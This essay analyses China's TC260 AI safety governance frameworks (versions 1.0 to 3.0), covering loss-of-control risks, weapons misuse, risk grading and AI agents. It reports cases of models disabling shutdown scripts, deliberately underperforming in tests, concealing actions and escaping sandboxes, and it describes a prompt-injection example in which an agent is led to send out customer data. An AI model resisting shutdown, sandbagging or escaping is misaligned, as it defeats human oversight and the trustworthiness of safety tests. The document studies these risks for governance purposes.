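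The same passage includes cyber weapons that automatically find and exploit software vulnerabilities across a wide range of targets. The framework lists more ordinary AI-assisted hacking, such as phishing and password cracking, as its own entry in the cyberspace group. TC260 seems to have separated the two by scale.

The other passage, section 3.2.4(c), is headed "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". It lists five possibilities: an AI system might acquire external resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware, seek external power and attempt "to seize control from humans". External resources could be money, computing power or user accounts.

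Self-awareness is out of place in this list. The other four items are kinds of behaviour, and testers can look for some of them in advance, for example by putting a model in an isolated environment and seeing whether it tries to copy itself. There is no accepted test for self-awareness, and a system could be dangerous without it. Computer worms, for instance, have copied themselves across networks for decades. An official who read the list as a sequence might wait for signs of consciousness before acting on a system that was already spreading without it.

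The Framework also explains the danger of AI seizing control less fully than the danger from weapons. In the weapons passage, a person has a harmful goal and AI removes an obstacle to it. For the seizure of control, the only cause given is the "fast development of AI technologies". The Framework does not discuss why a system would seize control, or what would happen to people if it succeeded.

Loss of control appears once more, in section 3.2.2(a), on AI in sectors such as energy and traffic. There it results from improper use or an outside attack, as when a hacker takes over a self-driving car. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, helps explain the two uses. It finds no established Chinese definition of the term for AI, but distinguishes two dimensions of the term's general meaning. A thing may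 stop working by its rules or as people wish, or people may lose the ability to operate and manage it. The hacked car could fit either, depending on whether the driver can still brake. Section 3.2.4(c) clearly refers to the second.

### Why loss of control is an ethical risk

The framework lists AI that seizes control under "ethical risks", just after social discrimination and changing views on employment, fertility and education. This placement is surprising, and TC260 does not explain it.

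The most likely reason is that the risk fit neither class well. The inherent risks in Framework 1.0 are defects that engineers already knew well, such as hallucinations and backdoors, and the application risks mostly come from people misusing AI. An AI system that acts against everyone's wishes is neither a familiar defect nor a case of misuse. The ethical group already included one broad, long-term concern, the effect of AI on the social order, so it was the easiest place to add another.

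Precedent may also have mattered. MOST's committee had included human control in its 2021 ethics norms, and the Initiative had called for AI that "always remains under human control". The mention of self-awareness is also more typical of philosophy than of a security engineer's list of faults.

The placement of uncontrollable AI affects the remedies, because TC260 assigned governance measures by group or class. If the risk were in the models and algorithms group, the table would match it with explainability research and responsible development. As an application risk, it gets the same five governance measures as phishing and fake news: grading of applications, traceability, specialist training, public education with industry self-regulation, and international cooperation. The label "application" also suggests a product in use, whereas a model could start to copy itself during training or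 testing. TC260 moved the risk out of the application class in the 2025 revision.

### From the weapons risk to its remedies

TC260 tries to prevent the misuse of AI for weapons by addressing the training data, the design of the service, and the provider's knowledge of how customers use it.

Under section 4.1.2(c), developers should select training data strictly and exclude "sensitive data" on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. A model that has never seen a procedure is less likely to reproduce it. TC260 does not define sensitive data, however, which makes it difficult to decide what to exclude. A company that designs medicines, for example, needs to know which molecules are poisonous. A capable model may also reconstruct some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science, or find it with a search tool.

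Strangely, the closing table pairs this measure with improper or poisoned training data and with data leaks, but not with the weapons risk. The drafters may therefore have seen it partly as a way to keep secrets out of a model that could reveal them. It is still the only measure in the document that would reduce the weapons knowledge in a model.

Section 4.2.2(a) calls for providers to limit a service to the user's actual purpose, remove features that people might abuse and refuse to go beyond the preset scope. This works well for a narrow product such as a bank's customer service assistant, which has no reason to answer questions about pathogens, but less well for a general chatbot, whose scope is nearly everything.

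Section 4.2.2(b) calls for better tracing of the end use of AI systems, to prevent uses such as making weapons of mass destruction. Export control has a similar requirement, that sellers of sensitive goods know who will finally use them and for what. A company that runs a model on its own servers can do something similar because it can see its customers' accounts and requests. Section 5.1 also calls in general terms for end-use management and for requirements on specific users.

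None of the 35 guidelines mentions weapons, but some of the general ones would still apply if, for example, an untrained person asked a chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The answer may be of little use if the developer has excluded the relevant data. The provider may detect the request through monitoring, and its contract should allow it to end the service. The provider should then report the request if it counts as a safety incident.

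These later steps fail if the person has downloaded the model and runs it at home, because the provider cannot see the requests, limit the service or cut it off. Only the exclusion of data still offers some protection. Yet in section 5.5, TC260 also recommends releasing AI technologies to the public on open-source terms, and it does not discuss how developers could trace the end use of openly released models. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, regard the 2025 revision as the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open-weight models, which anyone can download.

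The framework has two other gaps. None of its measures call for developers to find out how much their model would help a non-expert. The sections on training data and end use name nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, but omit the cyber weapons included in the original warning.

### From loss of control to emergency measures

The closing table lists only one technical measure against uncontrollable AI, section 4.2.4(b), under which AI systems in key sectors should have efficient "emergency management and control measures". The key sectors are the same as in the guidelines for users.

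An electricity company might follow this by making sure that its engineers can disconnect an AI system and run the grid themselves. This is a sensible precaution against many kinds of failure, but the duty applies only to systems used in key sectors, so it does not cover a highly capable model in a laboratory. If that model copied itself to outside servers, disconnecting the grid's AI system would not stop it. TC260 does not describe the emergency measures further. The "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" that Sheehan and Singer report are from Framework 2.0.

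Several of the governance measures could help indirectly. Registering powerful systems, under section 5.1, would show the authorities which models exist. Section 5.4 calls for continuous alignment of AI with human values, and section 5.6 for research on explainability, to prevent "malicious consequences resulting from unintended decisions" by AI systems. The emergency plans and drills in section 5.7 could include a runaway model. These measures would be useful against almost any serious failure, but none refers to an AI system that acquires resources or copies itself.

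The guidelines for developers are similar. Developers should produce "effective and reliable alignment algorithms" so that value and ethical risks are controllable. Since TC260 classes loss of control as an ethical risk, this guideline arguably covers it, though the rest of the guideline is about bias. Developers should also use sandbox simulations (isolated test environments), but TC260 does not say what they should test for. The guidelines also require developers to secure the training environment with cybersecurity settings and encryption, which mainly keep intruders out. Keeping a model from getting out would require other precautions, such as limiting its internet access. Returning a product to an earlier version would restore it but would not remove copies elsewhere.

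The clearest sentence on human control is in the guidelines for users in key areas, who should make sure that AI operates "under human authorization" and stays subject to human control, and should avoid relying on it completely for decisions. In the Initiative, the Cyberspace Administration of China had given the duty of keeping AI under human control to "R&D entities", the organisations that build it. TC260 said that it was implementing the Initiative, but it gave this duty to users and left it out of the guidelines for developers. A hospital can supervise how its doctors use a model, but it usually cannot inspect how the developer trained the model or check whether copies exist elsewhere.

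No measure in Framework 1.0 therefore deals specifically with the behaviour in section 3.2.4(c). Soon after the release, AI Safety in China welcomed the framework's "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks" but found that the technical measures "largely lack provisions targeted at these frontier risks". This criticism covers both kinds of extreme risk. It is accurate for loss of control but a little harsh for the weapons risk, since two technical measures name the weapons and a third would limit misuse.

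The framework was a first version, and TC260 promised to keep updating the control measures. Naming a risk also gives later standards a place to start, even when there is no good remedy yet. But some remedies were simple enough for a first version. TC260 could have told developers to test whether a model tries to copy itself, and to report it if it does.

### Ideology, cognitive warfare and export controls

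TC260 includes threats to "ideological security" in the first of its application risks, on harmful content, together with threats to citizens' lives and property. In Party usage, the term means protecting the official ideology against rival ideas, and engineers would probably not include it in a list of AI risks. The same entry covers false information, but true statements can also threaten the official ideology, so a company with a very accurate chatbot might still have an *anquan* problem.

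The framework's technical measure against harmful content is to prevent tampering with the model, which would not help if an untampered model gave an unwelcome answer about Party history. TC260's earlier document on generative AI already covered such answers in detail, and Sheehan and Singer describe control of politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules, so the framework's thin treatment of the problem does not mean officials cared little about it.

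The entry on cognitive warfare draws largely on China's diplomacy. In the Initiative, China opposed using AI to spread disinformation, intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order" or jeopardise their sovereignty. TC260 repeats most of this wording but presents it as a risk of AI. It adds that social media bots can shape public values and gain "discourse power", the ability to decide what people talk about and in what terms. Although the passage literally describes harm to other countries, it makes more sense as a rule that Beijing wants all governments to follow, which would also protect China. The countermeasures are domestic: detecting untruthful output, restricting abusive profiling of users and developing better tests for AI-generated content.

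Section 3.1.3(c), on the supply chain, covers foreign export controls. TC260 writes that "certain countries" use technology barriers and export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", which could cut off chips, software and tools. It does not name the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Initiative also objects to "unilateral coercive measures", but as an ordinary diplomatic complaint, whereas Framework 1.0 classifies them as an inherent safety risk of AI systems.

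The entry makes most sense if *anquan* includes the security of China's AI industry. By TC260's own definition it is a mistake, because an export ban is a foreign government's decision and not a technical flaw. A shortage of chips also does not make a model more likely to hallucinate or to help a terrorist, though a lack of supplies could cause some safety problems, for instance if a hospital could no longer get software repairs. TC260 does not object to every export control. Under section 4.1.2(f), those who supply AI models or algorithms abroad should comply with export control requirements.

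The remedy for supply chain risks is mainly industrial policy. Section 5.5 calls for joint development of AI chips, frameworks and software, for open-source release and for more diverse suppliers. Supply chain security therefore has its own governance measure, while loss of control has none. The drafters knew how to support a chip industry but had far less idea how to contain an AI system that resists control, so this difference doesn't prove that they thought chips more important than human survival. It does show how much the document is concerned with threats to China's AI, in addition to the risks AI poses.

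The diplomatic language may mean that TC260 was writing mainly for foreigners, and there is some other evidence for this. The committee published an official English version, and section 5.10 calls for an AI governance institution within the UN framework and more say for developing countries. *Governance framework promotes AI security* (Qiu, 2024), a China Daily report on the release, lists a "globally recognized" system of AI governance among the expected benefits. If foreign governments were the main audience, TC260 might have included the passages on extreme harm mostly to show that China shares their concerns.

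Sheehan and Singer judged Framework 2.0 to be a mainly domestic document, and much of their evidence applies to the first version too. TC260 released both versions at China's own cybersecurity week. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, it issued a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry out the framework. Such a plan would be useful to Chinese standards bodies and companies but of little use to foreign diplomats.

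The framework's earliest practical results were in labelling. Section 5.2 calls for explicit and implicit labels on AI output. AI Safety in China reported that on 14 September 2024, five days after the framework's release, the CAC published a draft that would require visible and invisible labels. The CAC is unlikely to have written the draft in five days, so TC260 was probably describing a policy the regulator had already chosen. Sheehan and Singer note that labelling standards had taken effect by October 2025.

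## The 2025 revision and its grading of risks

TC260's Framework 1.0 described the risk that an AI system might seize control from humans but offered no remedy specific to that risk. Framework 2.0, released on 15 September 2025, proposed a means of switching such a system off. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, reports that the preface attributes the quick revision to advances in AI that had gone "beyond expectation". The preface cites powerful reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and small open-source models that made AI much easier to deploy.

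TC260 kept the framework's general structure of principles, risks, measures and guidelines. It added a principle on loss of control, a class of "derivative" risks to society, a list of principles for trustworthy AI and a method for grading risks. It also reorganized the guidelines by stage of development and use. In its announcement, translated by Geopolitechs, the CAC called the revised framework a "technical document" and referred to "exploring risk grading methods", so officials presented the grading as a first attempt. The acknowledgements name Alibaba and Huawei, according to Sheehan and Singer, so some of the companies with products to grade helped write the text.

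### The fifth principle and trustworthy AI

The principles of Framework 1.0 concern how to govern, while the fifth principle, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control, concerns an outcome to avoid. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity specialist and professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explains it in Jiang's report as a duty to guard against runaway risks that could threaten human survival and to keep AI firmly under human control.

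An appendix on trustworthy AI supports the principle. In the first item on its list, quoted by Sheehan and Singer, TC260 calls for a human control system "at critical stages of AI systems", so that humans keep "the final decision-making authority". This is narrower than the demand in the 2021 Norms that AI always remain under human control, but it is easier for a company to act on, because the company has to identify the critical stages and put a person there. The critical stage might be the refusal of a loan at a bank, or the decision to connect a new model to the internet at a laboratory. The wording leaves that choice open, so a company could choose stages where a human decision causes it little inconvenience.

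The appendix also calls for value alignment, which means making a system act on human values. The 2026 version of the list includes respect for national sovereignty and a right not to be forced to take sides, according to OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*. An engineer cannot build either into a model, and both make more sense as demands on governments, presumably including any that press other countries to choose between American and Chinese technology.

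TC260 has since made the fifth principle more practical. Framework 3.0 names AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control as a leading concern and calls for a system of laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. The sentence about keeping AI under human control comes at the end and states the purpose of these measures.

### The class of derivative risks

Derivative risks are the wider effects of AI on society and the environment. TC260 warns that labour is losing value relative to capital, technology and data, with "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" in Jiang's translation. It also warns that the disorderly construction of computing centres is using up electricity, land and water. Users may become emotionally dependent on chatbots that imitate people, and relying on AI may weaken their ability to learn, do research and create for themselves. A passage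 on changing views of employment, childbirth and education is almost unchanged from Framework 1.0.

No single company causes most of these harms, which is a good reason to class them separately. A developer can fix a faulty model, and an employer can stop staff from misusing one, but neither can restore demand for labour across an economy.

Loss of control fits the new class less well, because one laboratory alone could cause or prevent an AI's escape, which is not true of unemployment. TC260 moved it there from the ethical risks of applications, where it had also been out of place. Framework 3.0 divides the matter between two classes. Models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers or refuse instructions are now an inherent risk, while AI that breaks away from human control altogether is still a derivative one.

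The 2025 passage on loss of control repeats most of the earlier list, from self-copying to self-awareness. The main change is that TC260 now writes that sudden "leaps" in intelligence "cannot be excluded", whereas Framework 1.0 mentioned only the fast development of AI as the cause. The passage still doesn't explain why a more intelligent system would compete with people for control. But if such a leap happens, a safety test that a system passed last month may reveal little about what it can do today.

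The new remedy is "mechanisms such as circuit breakers and one-click control", for use in "extreme situations". A circuit breaker usually trips by itself when a reading crosses a limit, while one-click control needs a person to notice the problem and act. A developer that installs a breaker must therefore decide in advance what should trip it, perhaps unexplained network traffic or repeated attempts to obtain passwords. These mechanisms improve on the general emergency measures of Framework 1.0, but they work only if the system cannot disable them. A year later, TC260 reported that some models had disabled their own shutdown scripts.

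### Weapons knowledge and open models

TC260 uses "loss of control" in a different sense when it refers to "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Here the phrase means that knowledge spreads to people who should not have it, which can happen even when the AI system follows its user's instructions perfectly.

Framework 1.0 had warned that AI could help non-experts obtain such weapons, and Framework 2.0 explains how. Developers train models on very broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about these weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they look up documents and draw on them when answering. Extremists or terrorists could use the model's knowledge and the retrieved documents to learn how to design, make and use the weapons, which would undermine existing controls. Sheehan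 and Singer consider this perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that models inevitably learn things with both civilian and military uses during training.

One proposed countermeasure is to "ensure exclusion of sensitive data" on these weapons from training, which TC260 had already recommended in 2024. This does not address retrieval, which brings in documents from outside the training data. To prevent the system from passing on sensitive data this way, a provider would have to control which sources it may search, or check its answers before the user sees them.

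The remedy for open-source models also falls short of the risks identified. TC260 warns that a defect in an open model can spread to the many products built on it, and that open models make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'". Its countermeasure is to strengthen the assessment of how security flaws spread from foundation models and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying, though they regard the acknowledgement of the risk as significant. The assessment might catch an accidental defect before it spread, but it would do little to stop a criminal from retraining a sound model.

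TC260 may have gone no further because Chinese developers were releasing many open models and the government generally supported them. In 2026, TC260 said more plainly that people can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that no one can repair every copy.

### Guidelines by stage

The 2024 guidelines were for particular audiences, such as developers and service providers. TC260 replaced them with guidelines for four stages: research and development, deployment, operation, and use. Geopolitechs counts more than 30 measures and finds them much more detailed than before. Framework 1.0 already had 35 guidelines, so the improvement is in their content. For instance, deployers should check outside tools for vulnerabilities, and providers should keep logs and watermark output during operation. Jiang reports that TC260 also wants governments to use deepfake detection tools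 when they publish information, and courts to use them when they collect evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes Framework 2.0 as structured guidance across the development and deployment of AI, and lists it among voluntary initiatives. Arranging the guidelines by stage suits a company that does everything itself, since it can work through them in order. It is less convenient when several companies share a stage. If a shop hires a software firm to adapt another company's model, all three may be involved in deployment, and they have to agree who checks the outside tools. State media promoted clearer responsibilities as one of the benefits of Framework 3.0. Under that version, companies should build safety into the design, development, launch, operation and retirement of a product, according to China National Radio's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

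### How the grading works

Framework 1.0 introduced only the idea of grading AI systems, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. In the revision, TC260 proposed a three-step procedure for grading the risks themselves.

The assessor first judges the application's setting, level of intelligence and scale. The setting largely determines how much damage a mistake can do. In practice, the level of intelligence should include how much the system can do without a person, because a program that only drafts a message is easier to supervise than one that sends it. Scale matters because a small fault can do a great deal of harm if it affects millions of people.

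The assessor then assigns one of five risk levels: low, moderate, considerable, major or extremely serious. The levels are ranked, but a hospital cannot tell from their names where "considerable" ends and "major" begins. Sheehan and Singer call the system "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". TC260 calls on each sector's regulators to adapt it, so transport and medical regulators may define the same level quite differently. That is sensible because the possible accidents differ so much, but it makes levels harder to compare across sectors.

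Finally, someone has to match safety measures to the risk level. The Framework is not binding, so a company must act on a grade of "major" only if a regulator or a mandatory standard requires it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard on classifying and grading AI applications, and China Briefing has since described a draft.

A system's grade depends heavily on how the assessor combines the three dimensions. A highly capable system with few users and no sensitive task gets a high grade if the highest dimension decides, but a middling one if the assessor averages them. This matters most for loss of control. A powerful model in a laboratory has no customers and no setting in the ordinary sense, so an average could make it look safer than a popular shopping assistant. The planned standard concerns applications, and a model still in training is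 not yet an application.

TC260 graded accidents more precisely than risks. Its emergency guide for generative AI services, also from September 2025, sorts incidents into four levels by whom they affect, the business losses and the harm to society, according to Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*. Providers must immediately report the more serious incidents, such as mass data leaks or grave violations of "core socialist values", to the authorities if five occur within 24 hours, if they affect more than 10,000 users, or if they may have bad effects on society. Numerical thresholds are easier to set for accidents because providers can count what has already happened, while grading a risk requires a forecast.

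### A shop's chatbot and a grid's control room

The following grades are illustrative, not an official assessment. The chatbot belongs to a small online shop, and the agent works in the control room of a regional power grid.

| | Shop's chatbot | Grid agent |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Questions about deliveries and returns | Electricity for homes, hospitals and factories |
| Level of intelligence | Answers from the shop's own documents; cannot issue refunds | Plans several steps and can operate switches |
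| Scale | A few thousand customers | One control room, several million people |
| Illustrative level | Low | Major or extremely serious |

The chatbot may invent a returns policy, and the shop may have to honour it or apologise. Modest measures are enough: a notice that the customer is talking to an AI, a way to reach a member of staff, and a regular check of past conversations. If the shop lets the chatbot issue refunds and look up addresses, the risk may rise to moderate, because a fraudster could gain by deceiving it. If a platform with 200 million customers adopts the same chatbot, the number of customers alone may raise the level again.

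The assessor has to decide what scale means for the grid agent, because only a dozen engineers use it but a blackout would affect millions. The sensible choice is to count everyone who would suffer from a failure, since otherwise some of the most dangerous systems would appear small. The grid company should then test the agent on a simulated network, limit which switches it can operate, give the engineers an independent way to disconnect it, and make sure they can run the grid without it.

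The engineers should also have the final decision, as the principles for trustworthy AI require. This is difficult for some grid faults, which need a response within a fraction of a second, too quickly for anyone to approve it. In such cases people can keep their authority only by deciding beforehand what the system may do alone. For slower decisions, such as taking a line out of service for repairs, the agent can propose an action for an engineer to approve. If the agent could only propose actions, its risk level might fall to "considerable", provided that the engineers actually examined its proposals.

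Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（下）*, a law firm's guide for companies, suggests a different scale for AI agents, with four levels based mainly on what they can access and change. An agent that summarises internal documents is on the lowest level. A customer service agent that handles personal data or orders is on the third, regardless of the shop's size, and one that changes live production systems is on the fourth. The firm also links human supervision to these levels. It considers checks after the event enough for low risks, but for high risks or irreversible actions it recommends that a person approve the action beforehand, two people review it, or a person carry it out. TC260's method gives more weight to the number of people affected, so the two scales can give different results. The firm's method is easier to apply because a company can quickly list an agent's permissions.

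### Changes to the grading in 2026

SESEC had already reported the five levels in Framework 2.0, although OhmyNews presents them and the detailed rules for each sector as additions of Framework 3.0. The 2026 revision mostly changed the emphasis. TC260 kept an appendix on grading, and the principle on agile governance now sets out two steps: grading a risk by setting, level of intelligence and scale, then matching the response to it. China National Radio also reports more emphasis on grading and on measures that fit the level of risk.

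Li Yangchun, of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped to draft Framework 3.0, told state media that companies should assess themselves, third parties should verify the results, and the regulator should make spot checks. Li also said the tests should change as the technology does. This would help with sudden leaps in ability, because an old result would no longer be enough. But the checks depend on the quality of the tests. Wang Zhiwei, of the CAC's data and technology centre, said in the same report that China urgently needs regular professional testing for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of models' safeguards.

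A company may take its grade seriously even if it has no legal duty to do so. In a state television interview carried in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law calls the Framework a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies. He adds that customers may trust a company more if it follows the guidance voluntarily. Measurement by regulators is probably the stronger motive, since few customers will ask what grade a chatbot has.

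### Wang Yingchun's claim of a "major leap"

Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, argued that the core aim of Framework 2.0 had moved from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Jiang reports that Wang called this a "major leap" in the logic of governance. According to Wang, the Framework now defends national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity. The CAC, which had guided the drafting of the Framework, published Wang's commentary on its website.

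Some of the new text supports Wang. The fifth principle makes loss of control a concern of the whole document, when previously it was one entry near the end of a list. The rule on final human authority and the off switches both respond directly to that principle. A company could put either into practice, and an inspector could check who has the authority and whether the switch works.

Other measures are too general to count as evidence of a new aim. TC260 calls for an AI safety assessment system, which would serve the fifth principle if it tested for self-copying or resistance to shutdown, but it could equally test for biased answers. Shared risk databases and risk grading would help with almost any danger. Sheehan and Singer add that the science of measuring AI safety is immature everywhere and that China trails the United States in evaluating frontier risks.

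Wang also draws too sharp a contrast between preventing risks and keeping control. Losing control is itself a risk, and human control was an aim of the 2021 Norms and of a guideline in Framework 1.0. Hong similarly overstates the change when he writes that Framework 2.0 brought existential risks into policy considerations. TC260 had already named weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI in 2024. Most of the nearly thirty risks in the revision, from invented answers to water consumption, have little to do with whether people can control AI. Sheehan and Singer expect political content to remain the regulators' first concern.

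The opening paragraph of TC260's principles for 2026 still makes preventing safety risks the starting point and ultimate goal, as in 2024. The same sentence gives first priority to the innovative development of AI.

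## The 2026 revision and its treatment of AI agents

Framework 3.0 is the current version. TC260 released it on 14 September 2026 in Jinan, at the opening of the national cybersecurity week, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). OhmyNews reports that 26 research institutes, universities and companies helped draft it. The framework still classifies risks and then proposes measures, but much of the new material concerns AI agents.

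AI products had changed since the previous version. In the state television interview carried by 杭州网, Wen Yuheng says that from late 2025 large models began to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. TC260's preface describes the same change, with models planning longer tasks and remembering more, and ordinary people using agents at work and on their phones. A chatbot's user may notice a wrong answer before acting on it, but an agent may send an email or pay an invoice before its user notices the mistake.

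### Self-improvement and human survival

In the preface, TC260 also writes that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend, in which models optimise and recursively improve themselves. Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better system, which then helps to build the next one. If each generation does this faster than the last, people have less time to test each system before its successor arrives. TC260 calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of AI development will go beyond what humans can foresee and control.

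The preface gives no figures for this trend and names no system that shows it. The wording could refer to developers who use AI to write code while people still decide what to build. It could also refer to a model that designs and trains its successor with nobody involved, which would be much harder to control.

If development accelerates, an annual revision of the Framework may be too slow. The second principle calls for governance that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology, with continual improvement and quick responses. This is a sensible aim, but officials can keep up with developers only if they know what is happening in laboratories, often months before a product appears.

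In the opening paragraph of the principles, TC260 calls for active study of consensus guidelines (共识性准则) on dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, but does not define catastrophic risk there. The guidelines would presumably be international, since the fourth principle names the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for agreeing on a global framework. TC260 has so far committed itself only to studying them. They might be a general declaration or include something a laboratory could apply, such as a level of ability at which developers should pause training.

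Under the first principle, Framework 1.0 called for prompt action against threats to national security, the public interest and people's rights. Framework 3.0 adds threats to "human survival and development" (人类生存发展). The list seems to run from smaller to larger groups of people, so putting these threats last need not mean that they have the lowest priority.

The addition gives officials who want to stop a dangerous project a better argument. Previously, they might have had to present a danger to all of humanity as a matter of national security. Acting promptly is still difficult, because regulators would have to respond to warning signs of a threat to human survival, whereas they can recall a faulty product after the first accident.

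### Behaviour that departs from expectations

TC260 describes possible warning signs in section 2.1.1(d), under the heading "behaviour that departs from expectations" (行为偏离预期). A model may break rules to complete a task or reach a goal. It may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and bypass safety protections. It may also deceive its testers, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions. TC260 lists this behaviour among the inherent risks of models, together with hallucination and attacks through malicious prompts.

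The reference to completing a task suggests why an AI system would resist people, which the two earlier versions left unexplained. A system could resist for this reason without wanting power or being conscious. Suppose an engineer tells a model to finish a long calculation, and a colleague then tries to shut the model down. Disabling the shutdown script would help the model finish the calculation. Extra computing power and passwords would also help with almost any task.

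A box in the text describes actual cases, which TC260 attributes to industry reports. A few models changed or disabled the script that would have shut them down, and kept working after users told them to stop. Some detected that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse, or concealed what they had done, to get a more favourable result. Others tried to raise their scores by exploiting flaws in the test environment, and broke out of it into real systems.

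TC260 does not name the models, developers or reports, so readers cannot tell from the box how often these things happened. The break-in resembles one in July 2026, when escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Standard mentions that case and another in August, when Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK's AI Security Institute. TC260 avoided embarrassing a Chinese company and accusing an American one by leaving out names shortly before talks between the two governments.

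The break-ins are stronger evidence than the resistance to shutdown, because the models affected real systems that were not part of the test. A model that resists shutdown in a test may not do so in ordinary use, since testers sometimes set up a conflict between the shutdown and the model's task.

According to TC260, such behaviour makes it harder to control and interrupt models and to trust safety tests. This creates problems for several remedies in the earlier documents. The right to halt an AI system in the 2021 Norms and one-click control in Framework 2.0 are of little use if the system does not stop. Risk grading depends partly on a system's level of intelligence, so a model that deliberately does badly in its assessment may get a lower risk grade and lighter supervision than it should. An assessor could partly guard against this by comparing the test results with the model's performance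 in daily use.

TC260 also criticises the safety mechanisms meant to prevent this behaviour. A model given too little safety training may not internalise the rules. In closed models, whose parameters are not public, the maker alone designs the safeguards, so outsiders find the rules hard to audit and users cannot adjust them. The criticism of closed models suits Chinese companies, many of which release open models, while their leading American rivals do not. It is still fair, because an outside expert who cannot inspect a model has to rely partly on what its maker says.

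### The four risks of AI agents

AI agents have their own section (2.2.1) under application risks. TC260 divides their risks into identity and permissions, planning, tools, and memory. Most of the examples begin with an attacker or a careless administrator rather than a model that breaks rules on its own. Mondaq's *从《智能体新规》看AI智能体的风险防范与合规治理（上）* (2026), the first part of a law firm's guide for companies, predates Framework 3.0 but gives practical examples of all four types of risk.

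An agent needs passwords and access rights to do its work. An attacker may steal these or impersonate the agent, or the agent's owner may give it too much access. In one of the law firm's examples, an administrator's agent keeps a login key in its memory, and an ordinary employee later persuades the agent to use the key to create an unauthorised account. The company may then struggle to show who was responsible, because the agent used valid credentials.

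Planning can go wrong when an agent misunderstands its instructions or strays from a sensible course, or when someone hijacks its goal. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in a web page, email or PDF. A company's agent reads the document, follows the instruction and sends customer data to an outside address. The attacker now controls the agent, which is quite different from an AI system that no one can control. The company can protect itself by filtering what the agent reads and limiting where it can send data.

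The entry on tools covers the programs and online services that an agent uses. Attackers can hijack or poison these tools, or corrupt the data they return. The law firm describes a fake email tool that sends messages normally but secretly copies each one to an attacker. A sound tool can also do harm if the agent has too much freedom to use it. For instance, a customer service agent that should only look up orders might start issuing refunds.

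Agents have short-term memory for the current task and often long-term memory for later use. TC260 warns that they may keep information they should not, remember things wrongly, or let someone steal or contaminate their memories. Contamination is hard to notice because the harm may come much later. For example, an attacker might repeatedly give a travel-booking agent false ticket prices, and the agent might approve orders at those prices in later sessions.

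The four entries do not cover failures that spread from one agent to another, which the law firm treats separately. In its example, someone contaminates a medical database, one agent changes patients' drugs accordingly, and another passes the changes on to the nursing staff's systems. Each agent may work as designed, so a company that tested them one at a time could miss the problem. According to OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 does discuss social platforms for agents and the "poisoning" of AI search, in which people plant material online so that AI systems will repeat it.

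### Embodied AI

Embodied AI acts through a machine such as a robot or a self-driving car. TC260 gives it its own section because software errors can now directly cause physical harm. Wen calls the separate treatment of agents and embodied AI a structural shift in governance. In his account, the internet once mainly carried information about the physical world into a virtual one, but agents' actions in the virtual world now affect the physical one.

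A robot may misread its surroundings if attackers interfere with its sensors or send it false signals, or if there is an obstruction or a sudden change in the light. A hallucination, a control fault or a broken part can lead to a dangerous movement. TC260 mentions factories, surgery and transport, where the machine may damage itself, disrupt production or injure someone.

Robots that care for people or keep them company bring other risks. Users may mistake a humanlike robot for something it is not, become emotionally dependent on it or be manipulated by it. The robot may also cross a person's physical boundaries. TC260 adds that it may be unclear who is responsible for an accident, which is a problem for a nursing home that buys the robot from one company and its software from another.

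Groups of robots can fail in ways that a single robot cannot. If one faulty machine blocks a passage in a warehouse, the others might all choose the same detour and bring the whole site to a halt. Attackers could also use one compromised machine to reach the others. TC260 applies this concern to production lines, drone swarms and cars that communicate with roadside equipment.

Physical machines need different emergency controls. A warehouse robot can usually stop where it is, but a car that stops suddenly on a motorway may cause a crash, and a surgical robot should not switch off halfway through a cut. Human control of the car or the surgical robot requires a safe way to finish the task or hand it over, as well as a stop button.

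### Attacks that people do not order

In section 2.2.3, TC260 distinguishes cyberattacks that people carry out with AI from attacks that an agent starts without an order. People with little technical knowledge can now describe an attack in ordinary language and have AI carry it out. They may even create a cyber weapon that operates and spreads by itself. Defences that look for fixed patterns may fail because AI can change its tactics during an attack.

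The same section warns that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities, presumably between countries. The day before the revision's release, China's minister of state security described two advanced American models as a serious danger to the country's infrastructure, according to The Standard.

According to TC260, an autonomous attack can begin with a legitimate task. Suppose a shop asks an agent to collect its competitors' prices. One website blocks the agent, so it guesses an administrator's password and copies the prices from the site's database. The shop never asked for a break-in and may not know about it. In serious cases, TC260 expects large incidents without warning. This is plausible because security services often look for hostile groups and their preparations, and here there would be neither.

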